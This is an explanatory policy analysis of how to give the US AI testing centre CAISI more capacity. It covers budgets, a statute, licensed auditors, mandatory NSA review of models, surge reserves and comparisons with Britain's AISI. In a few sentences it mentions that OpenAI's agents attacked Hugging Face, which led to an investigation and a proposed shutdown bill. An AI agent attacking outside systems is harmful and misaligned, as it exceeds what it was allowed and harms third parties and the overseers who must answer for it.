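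Illinois has gone further than the accord by passing an audit law for AI developers. Unlike a voluntary pledge, the law can't lapse because a company loses interest. But a state has no equivalent of CAISI or the NSA to tell it whether an auditor asked the right questions about a nerve agent or a cyber-attack. Congress could also override state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

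### Who judges the auditors?

Financial auditing shows why someone must supervise private evaluators. Companies choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company, which collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. The board's budget was about $400 million in 2025, about 40 times CAISI's appropriation, though it supervises a far larger industry.

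AI auditing is harder than financial auditing in one respect, because AI auditors have no common rules, while accountants agree on most of theirs. A developer could therefore choose the auditor whose test methods suit it.

Supervising auditors would take CAISI much less work than doing the audits itself. Suppose a thorough audit of one company's controls takes ten people three months, or 2.5 person-years. Auditing all six signatories would take 15 person-years, nearly a full year's work for the 16 testers in the earlier illustration of CAISI. Repeating a tenth of each audit would take 1.5 person-years. CAISI could manage that, but it would be extra work, because CAISI doesn't audit companies' internal controls now. It would also have to write standards, settle disputes and read the reports. If it licensed auditors too, as some have proposed, it would have to handle applications and inspections.

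Audits would save CAISI time only if it could use them to drop or shorten its own tests. A reliable audit of a model's safeguards, for example, could let CAISI spend its few weeks with the model on biology or cyber-attacks. Audits could also show which developers need closer attention. Both uses require CAISI to see the full reports, which the accord does not guarantee. A government that trusted a bad audit could also skip a test it needed.

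Private organizations have already done some work that governments would otherwise have had to do. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, a job that would have occupied much of CAISI's staff. Governments have also started to help private evaluators. In 2026 the international network completed its first best-practice guidance for them, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, eliciting a model's full ability and keeping logs. Officials can compare an audit with this guidance, but it does not make anyone responsible for doing so.

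The administration has not said how it will monitor the accord, according to the Associated Press. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokers. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and the commission can reject its rules and overturn its penalties. Without a similar supervisor, an AI industry body would leave developers judging the auditors they pay.

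## Which changes would give these bodies more capacity?

A larger budget would help CAISI soonest, and both parties in Congress and the President's science adviser support one. A statute establishing CAISI would make it harder to abolish but would not oblige anyone to act on its findings. Compulsory testing would achieve little until the government has enough staff to run the tests. None of the bills described here appears to have become law by early December 2026, and AISI still has no statute.

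### More money

U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would permit spending of $20 million a year on CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice its current appropriation. CAISI already has about $15 million a year with its temporary loan, so the increase over what it has now would be about a third. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June with three fellow Republicans and one Democrat.

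The figure is $20 million because a bill may not allocate more to an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and that is CAISI's current ceiling, according to Transformer. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call. He conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needs. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

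Support for a larger budget is unusually broad. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", though he named no sum. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million, FedScoop reported. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) also argued for more capacity; the magazine is published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank.

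However, H.R. 9363 would only authorize funding for CAISI, up to a certain sum. Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a separate law, and it could appropriate less than the authorized amount or nothing at all. Congress could also raise CAISI's budget without waiting for H.R. 9363, since CAISI got its $10 million for 2026 without a statute of its own.

Congress has not settled the appropriation for fiscal 2027, which began in October. In May the House proposed about $1 billion for NIST, a cut of $160 million (roughly 14%), according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the bill on 12 November. A stopgap law largely keeps government spending at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).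 By the end of November another stopgap looked inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, and the White House suggested that it could last until 31 March. CAISI may therefore spend half of the fiscal year at about its old budget, unable to promise jobs that depend on an uncertain increase.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, could also get more work in the meantime. The House Science Committee approved five other bills at the same meeting as H.R. 9363, and they would give NIST new duties such as tracking flaws in AI systems and measuring data centres' use of energy and water. If Congress passes these bills and the House's cut, NIST will have more duties and less money to carry them out.

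Assuming $300,000 a person, as before, $20 million would pay for 66 people, or for 33 people and $10 million of computing. CAISI could probably use that much within a year or two. A sudden rise to $100 million would be harder to spend well, because the centre cannot recruit that fast. Congress could raise the budget in steps, or let CAISI keep unspent money for several years so that managers do not rush to hire before a deadline.

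### Does money help without legal power?

Transformer also argues that a budget as large as AISI's might not give CAISI the authority it lacks. AISI itself has about eight times CAISI's regular budget but no more legal power over developers. The money has paid for more than 100 technical staff and for cyber ranges that CAISI would struggle to afford. AISI has also found faults that American developers acknowledged in their own publications. The British government therefore knows much more about frontier models than it would with a team of CAISI's size.

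But money has not enabled Britain to hold back a model, and much of AISI's influence comes from its close links with ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre. Even if Congress gave CAISI $80 million, the White House could still make its next decision about a model without consulting it.

AISI received its money and its political support together, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. Still, it shows that a generous budget can greatly improve testing without any new legal power. Whether anyone acts on the test results depends much more on who attends the meetings than on the budget.

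### A law of its own

H.R. 9363 would put CAISI into law for the first time and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a 16 June draft that the committee amended before approving, would keep the centre in NIST and testing voluntary. It would let CAISI make agreements for classified as well as unclassified evaluations, whereas NIST now gives it the lead only on unclassified ones.

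Several provisions in the draft would change CAISI's capacity:

- It could appoint up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them as much as the Vice President's official salary. That was $289,400 in 2025, or 48% more than the top salary in CAISI's December vacancy.
- The White House would have to include CAISI's director in any process it convened between agencies on AI policy. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council.
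- The public could not use freedom of information requests to obtain what developers give CAISI, and CAISI could not publish it without their consent. No federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities.
- CAISI would publish a definition of the systems it considers "covered", and update it as needed.

The pay rule is cheap, since paying all 15 experts the maximum instead of the ordinary top salary would cost about $1.4 million more a year, or 7% of the new budget. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit of 15 but withdrew it because he was not sure of the right number either. A limit could help retain lower-paid staff, who may leave if half of their office earns far more than they do for similar work.

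The director's guaranteed place in White House discussions might have mattered in June, when officials decided to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with little input from CAISI. But the draft sets no penalty for leaving the director out, and officials could still ignore the director's advice.

The limit on using developers' information should make companies more candid. But if a developer gives CAISI logs that reveal a dangerous ability, the Commerce Department might be unable to use those logs to restrict the model and would have to find the same evidence elsewhere. CAISI's own test results may fall outside the limit, since it covers information that a company provides. A company's lawyers would probably argue otherwise, so Congress should specify in the text whether the limit covers test results.

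A statute would also protect CAISI's staff. A Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish the centre or rewrite its basic duties with a press statement, so scientists with secure jobs elsewhere would have more reason to believe that a post at CAISI would last. Transformer expects this stability to help with recruitment. But the draft gives the director no fixed term, so the White House could still have a director removed after four days, as happened to Collin Burns. The law would also expire after five years. If the President signed it in January 2027, it would lapse in January 2032, a few months into the last fiscal year for which it permits spending.

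Duties that Congress writes into law might soon go out of date. The draft reduces this risk by letting the director take any other action needed to carry out the centre's broad purposes, and its expiry after five years would force Congress to review it. But five years is a short time for a body whose main problem is instability. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has better protection, because the 2022 Act that created it bars ministers from dissolving it for ten years.

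The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29–0 on 25 June. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists seven co-sponsors, five of them Republicans. In early August, Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still listed the committee vote as the latest action. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

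*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. That need not hurt the bill, since Democrats on the committee voted for it too. A broader bill from the office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, also begins with a section on CAISI.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's Technology Secretary, proposed something similar for AISI. He said he planned to make developers' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run day to day. No such law has followed.

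Kyle's plan combined binding commitments with arm's-length status for AISI, but Parliament could make either change without the other. Binding commitments would give AISI a right to test models, though developers might then volunteer less. Arm's-length status would make it harder for ministers to change AISI's priorities or suppress its results, but would give it no power over developers. It could also weaken AISI's influence, because ministers may listen less to a body outside their own department. Parliament could reduce that risk by requiring ministers to respond to serious findings within a fixed time.

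### A different home

Some members of Congress want to move CAISI out of NIST, and the tension between safety and the Commerce Department's economic mission has led a few to consider another department altogether, Transformer reports. Each alternative would bring CAISI closer to something it needs and further from something it has now:

| New home | Likely gain | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of Commerce | A shorter route to the Commerce Secretary, and freedom to take on duties that resemble regulation | NIST's reputation for neutral measurement |
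| A separate agency within Commerce | Its own budget and a more senior head | Lawyers, recruiters and other services it shares with NIST |
| Energy Department | Weapons scientists, cleared staff and supercomputers | Priority, since nuclear weapons and scientific research come first |
| Defense Department | Classified networks and knowledge of military uses | Trust among companies in dispute with the Pentagon, and some freedom to publish |
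| State Department | Diplomats and closer contact with allied institutes | Daily contact with other technical staff |

Moving CAISI to another department is only an idea so far. H.R. 9363 would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether CAISI should leave NIST, and the study would cover only options within Commerce. The Great American AI Act, a much broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce.

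The Energy Department is the strongest candidate to house CAISI outside Commerce, because no other department has both the weapons knowledge and the computers. But CAISI needs the department's scientists for only part of its work, and a merger would not give CAISI's own staff security clearances. Congress could get much of the benefit of a merger by making the 2024 agreement between the two departments binding and funding a fixed amount of laboratory staff and computing time.

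Any move also takes time. Lord Tarassenko estimated that AISI loses 12 months to a reorganisation, and CAISI has far fewer people to keep testing while others arrange new contracts, networks and security rules. Creating a separate institution could avoid this disruption at CAISI. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that Commerce sponsor a new FFRDC to work alongside CAISI.

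### Licensed auditors

The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI its first power over private companies by having it license "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers' models. Every frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, so CAISI would have almost no power over the developers themselves.

The main weakness of the White House Accord is that auditors depend on the developers who pay them. Licensing could still help, because an auditor that could lose its licence would have a reason to be strict. CAISI would need more staff before it could grant the first licence. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft allows for this with a budget of $300 million over fiscal 2027 to 2029 and salaries above the usual government limits.

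The bill would also have CAISI and CISA help maintainers of important open-source software find and repair flaws, partly through controlled access to frontier models, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The contents list in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* also includes sections on AI testbeds and international standards.

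The draft met opposition mainly because it would override many state AI laws for three years. Civil society groups, safety advocates and labour groups objected, and one group called the override "a generational mistake". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some Republicans, by contrast, objected that regulation could hold back innovation.

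The objection about state laws does not apply to licensing itself, because Congress could license auditors and leave state laws alone. The sponsors have broken the draft into smaller bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require more reporting of safety incidents, and audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, so the stricter bill may lose its Republican support.

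### Mandatory testing

The American AI Security Act goes furthest towards compulsory testing. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it works as follows:

1. The Commerce Department, with the Defense Department, NSA and others, writes rules for covered models.
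2. A developer gives NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after any major modification, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release.
3. NSA has 30 days to check whether the model could help with serious cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It may get 30 more.
4. The developer generally has to carry out NSA's recommendations before it releases the model.
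5. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead.

The deadline protects developers from endless delay, but it also makes the bill's effectiveness depend on how many testers the government has. In the earlier queueing example with two-week tests, a single team finishes 47% of them within 30 days. With 60 days it would finish about 79%, so even if every model got the extension, about one in five could go on sale before its test was finished. If the lengths of tests varied widely, about two in five could. Two teams would meet the deadline far more often, so Congress should fund the testers before the deadline takes effect.

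The bill also gives the power to NSA rather than CAISI. That would make sense for secret cyber tests, but NSA has less to offer on biology and would be the only judge of its own tests. The Commerce Department could use its rules to give CAISI part of the work.

Another proposal would let the government intervene after a model is finished. In July, two days after news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for a power to halt the release of models that could cause a catastrophe.

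The Commerce Department already used its export control powers to take two models offline in June, so a new law could add more by setting rules for shutdowns than by making them faster. It could specify the evidence officials need, require them to hear from CAISI first, and give the developer a quick appeal. Those rules would increase CAISI's influence more than a shutdown power alone would.

### Help arranged before a crisis

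Surge capacity is the extra work a body can take on at short notice. The closest proposal in Congress for adding it is the BRIDGE AI Act, under which CISA would run a pilot programme to bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, FFRDCs, universities and companies. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes it along with the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The board could spare CAISI's testers from reconstructing an attack when they should be testing the next model. But its members would have to vote before each investigation, which could delay it.

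A bill from two House Democrats would give CISA a year to set up an AI security task force drawn from its existing staff, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*. The task force could improve coordination and reveal where staff are missing, but it would not add any testers. House members have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has useful contacts but no laboratory. It plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

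CISA is a natural place for such a reserve because it is much larger than CAISI. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators want to give CISA about $2.68 billion for fiscal 2027. The proposed increase alone, about $77 million, is nearly eight times CAISI's annual appropriation. But CISA's specialists mostly defend networks, so CAISI would still need its own reserve of people who can get a model to show its full abilities or judge its answers on biology.

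The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since 2025, created a reserve of private security companies that sign contracts in advance to help governments during major cyber incidents. If no government needs them, they spend the prepaid time on preparation, such as looking for weaknesses. A similar reserve for AI could spend quiet periods building new test tasks.

A reserve for CAISI would not need to cost much. Suppose 20 specialists each worked for it 30 days a year, ten for training and 20 for emergencies. At $300,000 for a year of 220 working days, they would cost:

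20 × 30 × ($300,000 / 220) ≈ $820,000

Twenty permanent employees would cost $6 million. In a two-week crisis, the reserve would add 200 days of work, compared with 160 from the 16 testers assumed earlier. The reserve would be useful only if its members already had security clearances, computer accounts and contracts. CAISI would also need agreements with developers to let reservists see unreleased models, and agreements with national laboratories to fix the price of staff and computing time.

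A reservist's regular employer may need them during the crisis, as with staff borrowed from other agencies. CAISI could recruit from many employers and pay those employers to release people within a day or two. Conflicts of interest would keep AI company engineers out of much of the work, so universities, national laboratories and FFRDCs are better places to recruit.

### The case against expansion

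Private evaluators already test models, so a larger government office could end up repeating their work. Gottheimer argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is right about secret tests, but many of CAISI's tests use public benchmarks. H.R. 9363 has a provision against CAISI duplicating NIST's other AI work, but none against duplicating private work. It would make sense for CAISI to check a sample of private results on public benchmarks and save most of its time for tests that need government knowledge or a neutral evaluator.

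A second worry is that testing would slow down American companies. More staff for voluntary tests should have the opposite effect, because companies would wait less for testing. Mandatory reviews could cause delays. If every American release were delayed by 60 days and Chinese releases were not, the American lead in cyber skills, which AISI measured at four to seven months, would shrink to between two and five. Developers could still use their better models internally during the review, but their customers could not. Limiting mandatory reviews to the few most dangerous models would avoid most of this delay.

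Expanding CAISI could also give the industry more control over the body that tests its models. OpenAI has lobbied for a better-funded CAISI, and "tours of duty" would bring in staff who may return to a developer. The June draft of H.R. 9363 would require CAISI to consult AI developers, but not hospitals, banks or other customers, before it publishes any standard or guideline. Congress could add a sentence to the bill extending that requirement to customers.

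A small budget does not protect CAISI from industry influence. With more public money, CAISI could rent chips and hire engineers instead of relying on those that Anthropic promised after the June ban. It could also more easily publish a result that Anthropic disliked.
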